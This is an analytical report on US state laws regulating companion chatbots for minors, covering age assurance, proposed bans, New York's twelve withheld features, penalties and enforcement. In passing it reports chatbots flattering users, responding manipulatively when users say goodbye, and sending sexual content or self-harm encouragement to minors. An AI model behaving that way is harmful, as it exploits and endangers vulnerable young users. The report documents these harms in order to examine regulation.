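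Some people would lose access. An adult without a current ID might fail a document check and, if they look young, a selfie check too. Oklahoma Business Voice reported that Madeline Mitchell warned that HB 3544, the Oklahoma bill that would require age certification, posed data privacy risks and could lead companies to reduce access to common software in the state. She also said the bill could face a First Amendment challenge.

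How much these drawbacks matter depends on how well the restrictions protect minors. Hourly notices and a chatbot that declines to flirt would be a minor nuisance to an adult wrongly given the teenage version, but they could prevent months of romantic role-play for a 14-year-old. It is therefore reasonable to accept quite a few wrong flags, particularly if adults can correct them without providing a document. An outright ban, such as New York's October 2026 law or Oklahoma's HB 3544, makes each wrong flag more serious because the adult loses the whole service instead of a few features. It also gives teenagers a stronger reason to get around the age check.

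### The duties in Colorado and Georgia

A Colorado act signed on 29 May 2026 requires operators to use "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" to estimate users' ages, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2027 and covers other users as well as account holders, so it can apply to a teenager who opens a chatbot without logging in. Estimating the user's age range is enough, according to the legislature's fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

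The act's protections for minors still depend on what the operator knows, but the duty to estimate age makes deliberate ignorance much harder. Draft rules published in August explain how the state would decide whether an operator "willfully disregarded clear and convincing information" that someone was a minor, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). The law firm Seyfarth reports that the draft would not accept a user's own word about their age, would bar companies from making government ID the only method, and would require a new assessment when new signals suggested a different age. Operators would also have to report their users' age distribution and the methods they used.

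Under these rules, the 14-year-old's false birth date would not satisfy the company's duty, and her remark about ninth grade could require the company to reassess her age. The draft also addresses the main objection to SB 1521, because adults would always have an alternative to handing over an ID. Colorado's approach seems the best balanced of the state approaches so far, although "commercially reasonable" could let a small company use a cheap and inaccurate system. The annual reports would help with this problem only if they included error rates.

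Georgia's SB 540 imposes a narrower duty, which applies only to chatbot features that might generate sexually explicit content. Before a company gives anyone access to these features, it must use a commercially reasonable method of age assurance, and it must minimise the data it collects and keeps for this purpose, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026) announced on 15 May that the governor had signed the bill.

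The final wording could allow a selfie as proof of age. An earlier draft, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540* (2026), was stricter, listing a digital driver's licence, a government ID or a commercial method that met a federal standard for confirming a person's real identity.

Georgia's other protections apply where the operator "knows or should have known" that a user is a minor, according to the law firm Orrick. This test is broader than Oregon's because "should have known" can include facts that a careful company would have discovered. An operator that switched off its age prediction to avoid learning which users are minors would have a poor defence in Georgia, even for a chatbot with no sexual content.

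### California's choice: determine age or protect everyone

California went furthest with SB 1119, which requires the operator of a companion chatbot either to determine each user's age or to apply the protections for children to all users. The operator's duties no longer depend on whether it knows that a user is a minor. The bill, which the legislature named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

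A company that chooses to determine ages will start with a signal from the user's phone or computer. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the signal, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The developer never needs to see a document. Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. The signal system starts on 1 January 2027, according to EPIC.

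The signal is only as accurate as the age somebody entered. The Digital Age Assurance Act does not require the operating system to check that age against a document. If the 14-year-old's mother set up the phone with the right birthday, every companion app the girl installs will receive a signal that she is between 13 and 15. But if the girl set it up herself and claimed to be 22, the signal will identify her as an adult. This is still an improvement on asking at each sign-up, because parents often set up a child's first phone, and a child has less reason to lie when she isn't yet trying to get into a particular app.

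When no signal is available, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed regulations would allow facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but would reject a user's own declaration. The attorney general is due to finalise them by the end of 2026. Oddly, a company could then rely on an age that somebody typed into a phone for users of its app, but would need stronger evidence for users of the same product on its website.

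Few companies with general-purpose chatbots are likely to choose the option to protect everyone, although it sounds simpler. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists the act's default settings for children. The chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next, with a limited exception for users aged 16 and 17. Push notifications are off, and use is limited to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Under this option, the defaults would also apply to a 50-year-old until the operator had actual knowledge that he was not a child. Many adults would want to lift the limits, so the company would have to check their ages anyway. The option suits a product that nobody uses for long, or a small company willing to offer every user the children's version.

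An operator can also exclude minors. It must still determine users' ages and publish a description of its method, but it is exempt from most of the act's other duties, including the risk assessments and independent audits. Some companies will probably find that cheaper than running a compliant service for teenagers.

SB 1119 deletes the protections for known minors in California's earlier law, SB 243, including the reminder every three hours to take a break and the limits on sexual content. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless another provision keeps the old rules in force, California will have weaker protections for minors during those six months than it has now.

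Companies will not have to build all of this separately for each state. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same estimation techniques to satisfy California and Colorado. Colorado has also passed its own age-signal law, which protects operating system providers and app stores from liability for an erroneous signal if they make a good-faith effort to comply (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). A company that receives a signal marked "13 to 15" from a phone in Idaho or Iowa would find it very hard to deny being reasonably certain that the user was a minor. The company could avoid receiving such signals by requesting them only where the law requires it to, and neither the Idaho nor the Iowa act prohibits this.

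## Should minors be barred from companion chatbots?

When a company knows that a user is a minor, a law can require it to block the user or to provide a safer product. The five enacted laws let minors keep using the chatbot but restrict what it may do. Oklahoma's legislators advanced both approaches at the same time. New York has since enacted a law that falls between the two. It lets minors use chatbots but withholds twelve features, including most of those that make a chatbot a companion.

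Good evidence supports removing romance, sexual content and simulated need from chatbots that minors use. The case for barring minors from a whole class of products is weaker, partly because nobody has shown what they would use instead.

### Oklahoma's two bills

In February, both Oklahoma bills were bans. As The Frontier described it before the session, HB 3544 would have kept social AI companions and human-like chatbots away from minors, except for some therapeutic or clinical uses under professional supervision. SB 1521 included a ban and age checks, and would also have prohibited building chatbots with "reckless disregard" of the possibility that they could solicit minors for sexual conduct, KGOU reported. Oklahoma's proposed freeze on unverified accounts and $100,000 fine resemble provisions of the GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025.

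Warren Hamilton, who sponsored SB 1521, had not settled how the age check would work. Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to bar minors from AI companions until 18* (2026), an automated summary of the February hearing, reports that he was considering having users upload government ID to an outside verifier. He acknowledged that he did not yet have a way to stop an adult from uploading his own ID for a child. The summary also mentions "reverification" every 30 minutes, which Hamilton defended as a way to remind users that they were talking to a machine. That reason fits a disclosure requirement better than an age check, so the software that wrote the summary may have merged two provisions.

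By 23 March Hamilton had dropped the ban. He told the full Senate that the committee's version had been "pretty drastic", according to Citizen Portal's *Senate advances bill to regulate AI ‘social companions’* (2026), and offered a substitute with safeguards for minors' accounts and no photo ID requirement. He said Georgia had already signed the same language into law, but the Georgia Senate did not announce the signing of the state's chatbot bill until 15 May.

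HB 3544 remained a ban but covered fewer products after it was amended. On 25 March, its sponsor, Cody Maynard, led a House amendment that focused it on social companions designed to simulate emotional relationships (Citizen Portal, *Votes at a glance*, 2026). The later text excluded general virtual assistants, search engines and anything not primarily marketed for companionship (BillTrack50, *OK HB3544*, 2026). These exclusions largely met the objection in Oklahoma Business Voice that the bill could limit access to common software.

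| | SB 1521 in February | SB 1521 from 23 March | HB 3544 as filed | HB 3544 from 25 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | AI companions | Conversational AI more generally | Social companions and human-like chatbots | Social companions only |
| Minors' access | None | Allowed, with safeguards | None, with a clinical exception | None |
| Age checks | Yes, probably by ID | No ID upload | Reasonable verification | Reasonable steps to keep minors out |

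The two sponsors had meanwhile taken on each other's bills. BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1521* (2026) lists Maynard as its principal House author from 2 March, and Hamilton presented HB 3544 to a Senate committee in April. On 6 April, Maynard told a House committee that HB 3544 "basically says that minors are not allowed on those systems at all", according to Citizen Portal's *Rep. Mader presents bill to require AI systems to disclose to minors* (2026), which gets his name wrong. SB 1521 would instead let minors use general-purpose systems and require reasonable safeguards.

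The bills made a coherent scheme because each filled a gap in the other. Under both, a 15-year-old would have lost access to companion chatbots on Character.AI but kept ChatGPT, with protections against encouragement of self-harm. HB 3544 alone would probably not have covered ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, and SB 1521 alone would have let minors keep using companions.

Hamilton filed two amendments to HB 3544 on 21 April, apparently one to replace the text and one to restore the title, but the Senate never voted on them. Maynard told Oklahoma Watch in June that he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas, HPPR reported, but he can run only eight bills a year.

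### New York's twelve features

Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's S9051B with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers generative AI systems that people can talk or write to and that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT and Gemini. A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

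The left column paraphrases the list in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). The right column is a judgment about how much each item affects a general assistant not built as a companion.

| Feature withheld from minors | Would a general assistant do this? |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Mostly in role-play |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | If it calls itself the user's tutor |
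| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Often, if asked which poem is better |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Often |
| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | Sometimes |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours before | Yes, if it has a memory |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Rarely |
| Other companion-like or deceptive features that the attorney general identifies | Depends on future rules |
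| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | When safeguards fail |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | When safeguards fail |
| Putting engagement ahead of its safety limits | Hard to tell from outside |
| Sexually explicit material | When safeguards fail |

An operator must withhold all twelve from every user in New York until it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A typed birth date counts only if it indicates that the user is a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that either avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. If a check wrongly identifies a 16-year-old as an adult, the operator has probably still complied, because the act protects only users the operator actually knows are minors.

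The law comes close to a ban on companion products for minors, because a chatbot can hardly play a girl's boyfriend if it can't claim a relationship, ask how she is feeling or remember what she said yesterday. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Hochul as saying that minors would no longer have chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". But ChatGPT could stay available to minors in a blander form.

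The blander form also has drawbacks. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended and prohibited behaviour began. The rule on memory is clearer but may be worse. A student who mentions on Monday that she has dyslexia would have to mention it again on Tuesday to get explanations that suit her. The act also has no exception for safety, so an operator might break the law by using a teenager's despairing messages from last week to recognise a crisis tonight. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the act, and this problem would be a good one to address first.

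### Bans that depend on what a chatbot could do

California's legislature tried a different test in 2025. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* explains. The list covered:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
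- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging crime or harm to others
- erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- putting engagement ahead of the other limits.

No current chatbot could meet the standard if it were taken literally. A language model can produce almost any sentence with some small probability, and in the tests by Mock and colleagues, every model failed some of the safety criteria, even when told it was talking to a teenager. A company that had read those results could hardly call a failure unforeseeable.

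CCIA (2025), the trade association that later lobbied in Hawaii, led a coalition that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Its letter acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but objected that its definitions were vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable. The coalition told legislators that a general-purpose model might give weight-loss tips that are harmless to most people but encourage a user's undisclosed eating disorder. It also raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa, where a good answer might have to take the child's beliefs into account.

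Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he supported the bill's goal but warned that its restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that adolescents must learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that the state couldn't prepare them by keeping them away from it. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed the veto on the industry's "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

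Lobbying may well have influenced the veto, but Newsom's worry was reasonable. A cautious company that could not be sure of meeting the bill's standard would probably have excluded everyone under 18. His point about education is a good reason to let a 14-year-old use ChatGPT for chemistry, but it doesn't extend to simulated girlfriends, because teenagers can learn to spot false claims without them. The argument worked against AB 1064 because the bill defined companion chatbots so broadly that, according to the legislature's own analysis, they included the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

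OpenAI supported SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026 instead of AB 1064. CalMatters reported that he signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16 on the same day. He was therefore willing to accept a ban on a narrower product with younger users.

Connecticut has enacted a test much like the one he vetoed. SB 5 became law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut signs comprehensive AI bill into law*. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* explains that an operator who knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 may not provide a companion if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion is capable of any of the listed harms. Mondaq's *Connecticut enacts comprehensive AI legislation* says the list covers encouragement of harmful behaviour, unauthorised mental health services, romantic or sexual interactions and manipulative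 engagement tactics. A heading in DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls the rule a potential ban on providing chatbots to children.

A court would probably not read the law as barring minors from all companion chatbots. Connecticut requires a notice to minors every hour, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes, which would be pointless if no companion chatbot could lawfully serve minors. The law more likely requires a company to test its product with the safeguards on and keep minors out if it still expects one of the harms. Even this milder requirement would bar minors from apps whose purpose is romance.

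### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI has already tried something close to a ban. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the feature that had worried parents and regulators most, by 25 November. Until then it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap in steps. Teenagers could keep their accounts and still make videos and stories with the characters.

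There seems to be no public count of how many of those teenagers moved to other services, and no published study of whether they became happier or lonelier. Later surveys don't answer either question. Common Sense Media asked in March 2026 whether children had ever discussed their feelings with AI, so a yes could refer to a conversation from before the restriction.

Character.AI is better placed than anyone to find out how barring minors from companion chats affects their loneliness. Users who were 17 years and 11 months old on the cut-off date lost access to the chats, while those who had just turned 18 kept it, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. If the younger group felt less lonely after a month and the older group had not changed, the restriction would be the most likely reason. Researchers would also need to ask which other apps people had used, since some teenagers may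 have moved immediately to a rival companion chatbot.

### The argument for a ban

The case for barring minors from companion chatbots seems to need four premises:

1. Companion chatbots seriously harm some minors.
2. Safeguards do not prevent that harm reliably enough.
3. Minors lose little by going without these products.
4. A ban would keep most minors away without sending them to something worse.

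The evidence that some minors come to serious harm is strong enough for a legislator to act on. Juliana Peralta's chat logs show that a companion platform sent her unwanted sexual content when she was 13, which is serious whatever one concludes about her death. When Hamilton presented HB 3544 in April, he also cited UC San Francisco research on hospitalisations that he linked to "social companion psychosis", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances ban on AI social companions for minors, citing safety concerns* (2026). Hospital admissions can show that a harm exists but not how common it is, and a ban also applies to teenagers who are not harmed.

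Safeguards sometimes fail, and small failure rates add up. Even when instructed to avoid romantic role-play, the models that Mock and colleagues tested failed on romantic or sexual boundaries 5% of the time. If every risky conversation carried an independent 5% chance of failure, a teenager who had 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. At a 1% failure rate, the chance would still be 18%. These figures are only illustrative, because the tests used simulated teenagers in deliberately difficult scenarios. They suggest that a heavy user will eventually see a failure if the company relies on the model to follow its instructions. But a company can remove some features with ordinary code. If it removes memory, for example, the chatbot can't bring up something a teenager confessed the night before, even when the model's safeguards fail.

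How much minors would lose depends on which products the ban covers. Most of the evidence of benefit concerns chatbots in general, not companions. The final version of HB 3544 would have let minors keep using ChatGPT, while the original bill's ban on human-like chatbots might have prevented it. The premise that minors would lose little is therefore plausible for a narrow ban but poorly supported for a broad one. Even a narrow ban could be hard on an isolated 16-year-old whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot character.

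Whether a ban would leave minors better off is the least tested part of the argument. Some minors would get past the age check, and others would look for a service without one. A state can fine a large American company more easily than a small app run from abroad, and a teenager with a good computer can run an open model at home with no operator. The alternatives may also be worse. In tests by De Freitas and his co-authors, PolyBuzz and Talkie responded manipulatively about twice as often as Character.AI when users said goodbye. A ban could still do good if most teenagers lost interest, which is possible because few of them talk to AI for company.

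Another disagreement is over whether parents should be able to consent. Senators asked Hamilton whether a parent could do so under HB 3544, and he said no. KGOU reported that another Oklahoma measure, SB 885, would have limited minors' use of chatbots without parental consent. A mother might reasonably want her shy 17-year-old to practise conversations with a character, and a ban overrides her judgment about her own child. But requiring consent would protect children less than it seems to, because a parent may approve an app without trying it. California's SB 1119 gives parents a more useful role by requiring operators to alert them when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

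Hamilton compared HB 3544 to a "lifeguard type scenario". Lifeguards can close the pool, but they mostly watch people swim, which is closer to what SB 1521 would have required.

The hardest problem for a ban is deciding which products are companions. HB 3544's definition relied partly on marketing, so a company could have avoided it by advertising the same chatbot as an assistant. A definition broad enough to prevent that would also cover the assistants that teenagers use for homework. A rule that withholds features avoids this choice because it applies to flirting or pleading whether the product is called a companion or an assistant. New York's list of withheld features takes this approach but goes too far in places. It would be easier to defend if it let a chatbot give a student its view of a poem and remember that she had talked about suicide.

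## Who enforces the laws, and what does a violation cost?

In Idaho, Iowa and Hawaii, only the state can enforce the chatbot law. In Oregon, only injured people can enforce it, by suing. Washington allows both. Idaho and Iowa cap penalties at $500,000 per company, a small sum for a company like OpenAI, unless actual damages are higher. The other three states set no overall cap.

Nobody seems to have won a penalty or judgment yet under Hawaii's law or California's SB 243, the two most relevant laws already in force. States have instead sued chatbot companies under general consumer protection laws.

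### What 2,000 missed notices could cost

Suppose a company knows that 2,000 of its users in one state are minors, and a software fault causes each of them to miss one required notice. The table counts each missed notice as one violation.

| State | Who can act | Amount per violation | Limit | Cost of 2,000 missed notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Iowa | Attorney general | $1,000 | $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if greater | $500,000, unless actual damages are higher |
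| Oregon | People who suffer a loss or injury | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | None | Up to $2 million, if all 2,000 can show an injury |
| Washington, state suit | Attorney general | Up to $7,500, and possibly $5,000 more | None | Up to $15 million, or $25 million with the extra sum |
| Washington, private suit | People injured in their business or property | Actual damages, which a judge may triple | Tripling can add at most $25,000 | Depends on what each person lost |
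| Hawaii | Attorney general or Office of Consumer Protection | $500 to $10,000 | None | $1 million to $20 million |

In Idaho and Iowa, a company that committed 2,000 violations, each involving a different child, would owe $2 million without the cap. With the cap, it would owe $500,000, or $250 per child. After the first 500 violations, only a court order or proof of larger actual damages can put more pressure on the company. The New Mexico jury's penalty against Meta was 750 times the cap. Neither act specifies whether the cap resets each year or with each lawsuit.

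The two acts also leave unclear who would receive actual damages. The Iowa Legislature directs civil penalties into the state's general fund, and neither state lets a family sue under its act. The parents of a harmed child might therefore get nothing from a case the state wins.

Oregon's total depends on how many people sue. If only 100 of the 2,000 sued and proved an injury, the company would owe $100,000. A judge can also make the company pay a winning plaintiff's lawyer, and without that possibility, few lawyers would take a $1,000 claim. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out that the attorney general can enforce Oregon's privacy and consumer protection statutes but not this act.

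Washington treats a breach of its chatbot law as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act. *RCW 19.86.140* sets the state penalty at up to $7,500 per violation and adds $5,000 for unlawful practices that target or affect people because of characteristics such as age. Failing to give minors the required notices might trigger the extra $5,000. The $25 million figure includes that amount for every violation, but the wording does not make clear whether it applies that way.

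Private suits in Washington involve smaller sums. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090*, a judge may triple a plaintiff's damages, but Terms.Law's *Washington Consumer Protection Act Demand Letters* explains that the increase cannot exceed $25,000. If a companion chatbot persuaded a boy to spend $4,000 of his parents' money on virtual gifts, the parents could recover $12,000. If he spent $20,000, the limit would reduce their maximum recovery from $60,000 to $45,000. They probably could not recover for his distress, because it is not an injury to "business or property".

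Hawaii's penalty range comes from *HRS §480-3.1*, which covers unfair and deceptive practices in general. A company would probably pay less than the maximum in Hawaii or Washington for an accidental fault, since judges in both states can choose a lower figure. Oregon's judges have less room to be lenient because the $1,000 amount is fixed.

### What counts as one violation

None of the five acts defines a violation. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) notes that a violation might occur in Oregon each time someone uses a deficient chatbot, or several times in a single conversation. If every message counted as a violation, one user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars and a class action tens of millions, according to Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*.

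Suppose a girl in Oregon chats for three and a half hours every evening for 30 days and never gets the reminder due after three hours. She can recover $1,000 if the court counts violations by user, or $30,000 if it counts them by missed reminder. If the chatbot also sent her 20 flirtatious replies each evening, counting every reply would add $600,000.

A court should be reluctant to count each flirtatious reply as a separate violation. The company's duty is to take reasonable measures against flirtation, and a single failure to take them could produce all 600 replies. But the act requires a reminder at least every three hours, so each missing reminder is naturally a separate violation.

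Hawaii's statute also makes each day of a violation a separate violation. If a judge counted only days, a fault that affected 2,000 children on one afternoon could cost a company as little as $500. The state would surely argue that each affected child is a separate violation. In Idaho and Iowa, the method of counting stops mattering once a company reaches 500 violations, unless actual damages are higher.

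Illinois has already had this dispute over how to count violations. Its biometric privacy law lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. Baker Botts compares Oregon's law to the Illinois law because the latter led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that every scan was a separate violation, and the next year legislators amended the law to limit each person to one recovery. Oregon's legislators could have avoided a similar dispute by specifying how to count violations.

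### What injury a missed notice causes

To sue in Oregon, a person must show that the violation caused a definite financial or property loss, or some "other injury in fact". Baker Botts calls this a low bar. It is lower than Washington's, since an injury in fact could include emotional harm. But it is higher than the bar under Illinois's biometric law. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people could sue under that law without showing any actual harm. Oregon may therefore see far fewer suits than the comparison with Illinois suggests.

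A claim over a missed notice will often fail this test. A girl who always knew she was talking to software has no obvious loss if the reminder doesn't appear. She might say that with a reminder she would have logged off at seven, but instead she stayed up until two and fell ill. The company's lawyers could answer that no experiment has shown that such reminders make teenagers stop. A boy who paid for a subscription because he thought he was talking to a real woman has a much better claim, because he can point to both the false belief and the money he spent.

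Injury is easier to show when a chatbot has sent sexual messages to a 13-year-old or ignored a user who said she wanted to die. The fixed $1,000 helps because a plaintiff who proves some injury doesn't have to put a price on distress, which is hard to value. The Oregon Legislative Assembly also gave the right to sue to any injured "individual", not just to users, so a mother who paid for her daughter's therapy could argue that she lost money herself.

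The four states where officials can sue largely avoid this problem, because their acts let the state seek a penalty without proving that anyone was hurt. The duty to show notices is the one best suited to state enforcement, since a company can fail to show thousands of them without causing any single child a provable loss. Oregon relies entirely on private suits, so its enforcement of the notice duty will probably be the weakest of the five.

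### The protection for model developers

The Idaho, Iowa and Hawaii bills each shield a model's developer from liability under the act for a chatbot that someone else builds with the model. Iowa's protection may be slightly narrower. It applies when the developer would be liable "solely because" a third party used its model, which might leave room for a case against a developer that also helped design the chatbot.

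There are good reasons for this protection. The model's developer usually doesn't know that a user is 14, and it doesn't control the app's timers, labels or parental tools. A developer liable for every app built on its model would probably turn away small customers or charge them for the risk. If it had released the model for anyone to download, it couldn't cut off an app that broke the law.

But a chatbot's behaviour also depends heavily on the model. When Mock and colleagues gave models the same safety instruction, the worst failed nearly six times as often as the best. A startup using one of the worse models can only partly correct its behaviour, and if the startup breaks the law, it may be unable to pay the penalty. Protecting developers makes sense for missing notices and parental tools, but is harder to justify for sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, which better model training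 could reduce.

The protection doesn't cover OpenAI for ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public itself. It also doesn't stop a family from suing a developer for negligence or a defective product. The Oregon and Washington bills have no such provision, but they impose duties only on operators, so a company that only supplies the model would probably not be liable under them either.

### The dispute over private suits

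Trial lawyers, bereaved parents and child safety groups generally want families to be able to sue. An attorney general has limited staff and may have other priorities or not want to fight a large employer. Penalties also go to the state, whereas the person who was hurt receives any damages. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may be the only proof that somebody designed a chatbot's praise to keep children attached. Bloomberg Government reported that the model bill by Winters and colleagues would classify chatbots as products and set standards for liability.

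Companies and business groups reply that vague duties and fixed damages invite weak claims. Oregon's act doesn't define an "emotional topic", and Troutman Pepper Locke warns that a plaintiff may need only a claim good enough to survive early dismissal to "extort a settlement". Baker Botts gives the example of a hospital chatbot that used to book appointments but started asking patients how they are coping after a supplier's update. The hospital may not realise that the law could apply to it. Both firms advise businesses and have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the hospital example is realistic. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, nobody testified publicly against Oregon's bill, so legislators may have heard little of this criticism before they voted.

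Washington's experience suggests that a right to sue does not by itself lead to many lawsuits. The state's chatbot law copies its enforcement provision from the My Health My Data Act, which many people expected to produce a lot of litigation. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) report in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* that those suits had yet to materialise by March 2026. Neither Washington law offers a fixed sum per violation, whereas Illinois' biometric law does and has produced thousands of suits. The fixed sum probably matters more than the right to sue, so companies have most reason to watch Oregon, which offers one.

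Idaho, Iowa and Hawaii rule out private suits under their acts and go further by providing that the acts cannot support a private right of action under any other law. In Idaho, a family whose son died could still sue a chatbot company for negligence, but the company would argue that the family could not use its breach of the act to help prove their case. Hawaii's position is less clear because its act also preserves remedies under other laws.

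The advocates have the stronger case where a child has been seriously hurt, since a $500,000 penalty paid to the state does not compensate the family, but the businesses are more persuasive on notices, where a company could owe a large award for a fault that hurt nobody. A legislature could let families sue over sexual content and failures to respond to suicidal users, and leave missed notices to the attorney general, though none of the five states divided enforcement this way.

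### Enforcement so far

Kentucky, which has no companion chatbot law, was the first state to sue a chatbot company over harm to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that he relied on the state's consumer protection and data privacy acts, among other laws, and asked the court to bar the company from unfair and misleading practices.

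Kentucky Attorney General Coleman alleges that Character.AI presented its product as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) adds that he also sued the two founders and wants $2,000 for each wilful violation. If the company in the example had wilfully withheld its 2,000 notices and a Kentucky court treated each as a violation, the penalty at that rate would be $4 million, eight times the cap in Idaho or Iowa. Coleman also argues in the complaint that Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors was incomplete, because they could still set up romantic scenarios between characters in a feature called Stories.

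No court appears to have ruled on these claims, but Coleman has had some success with a similar argument against TikTok. LEX 18's *Judge clears way for Kentucky AG's TikTok lawsuit to proceed* reports that a judge in another Kentucky county refused to dismiss that suit, finding that the state had sufficiently alleged that TikTok designed its platform to exploit young users' vulnerabilities. The attorneys general of Idaho and Iowa are using the same approach in the suits they filed against OpenAI in October.

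Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month, which makes any fine against it harder to collect. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a consumer protection case, but the state has to wait for its money alongside other creditors. A group of states that had been investigating the company told the bankruptcy court they had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

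The company then put its platform up for auction, along with private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belong to registered minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, names Hawaii, Idaho, Oklahoma, Oregon and Washington among them, but not Iowa.

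In their objection, the states made an early attempt to use the new laws. In *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Hong (2026) quotes them as arguing that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards that "companion-chatbot laws require". They also asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) reports that the states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Losing its models could cost a chatbot company far more than a fine would.

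On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for its platform, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid was worth over $32 million, so Washington's maximum penalty for the 2,000 missed notices would be nearly half that amount. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the sale still needed a judge's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. Whatever the terms of the sale, a buyer that offers the chatbots in Oregon or Washington after 1 January will be an operator under those states' laws and must follow them.

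Of the five acts, only Iowa's orders the attorney general to write rules. The rules could settle how to count violations and whether the $500,000 cap ever resets. No draft seems to have appeared yet, although Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for that state's law in August.

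## Do the laws violate the First Amendment?

No company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026, so no judge has decided whether one violates the First Amendment. The basic notice that a chatbot is AI and the core limits on sexual content would probably survive a challenge. The rules on romance, praise and emotional manipulation are the most vulnerable to one, because they depend on what the chatbot says.

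xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the closest cases. It sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems, partly on free speech grounds, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge refused to block the ban, Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. The judge partly relied on xAI's delay of almost three months in suing, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises. A company that now seeks an early order against Washington's chatbot law, which the governor signed in March, could face the same objection.

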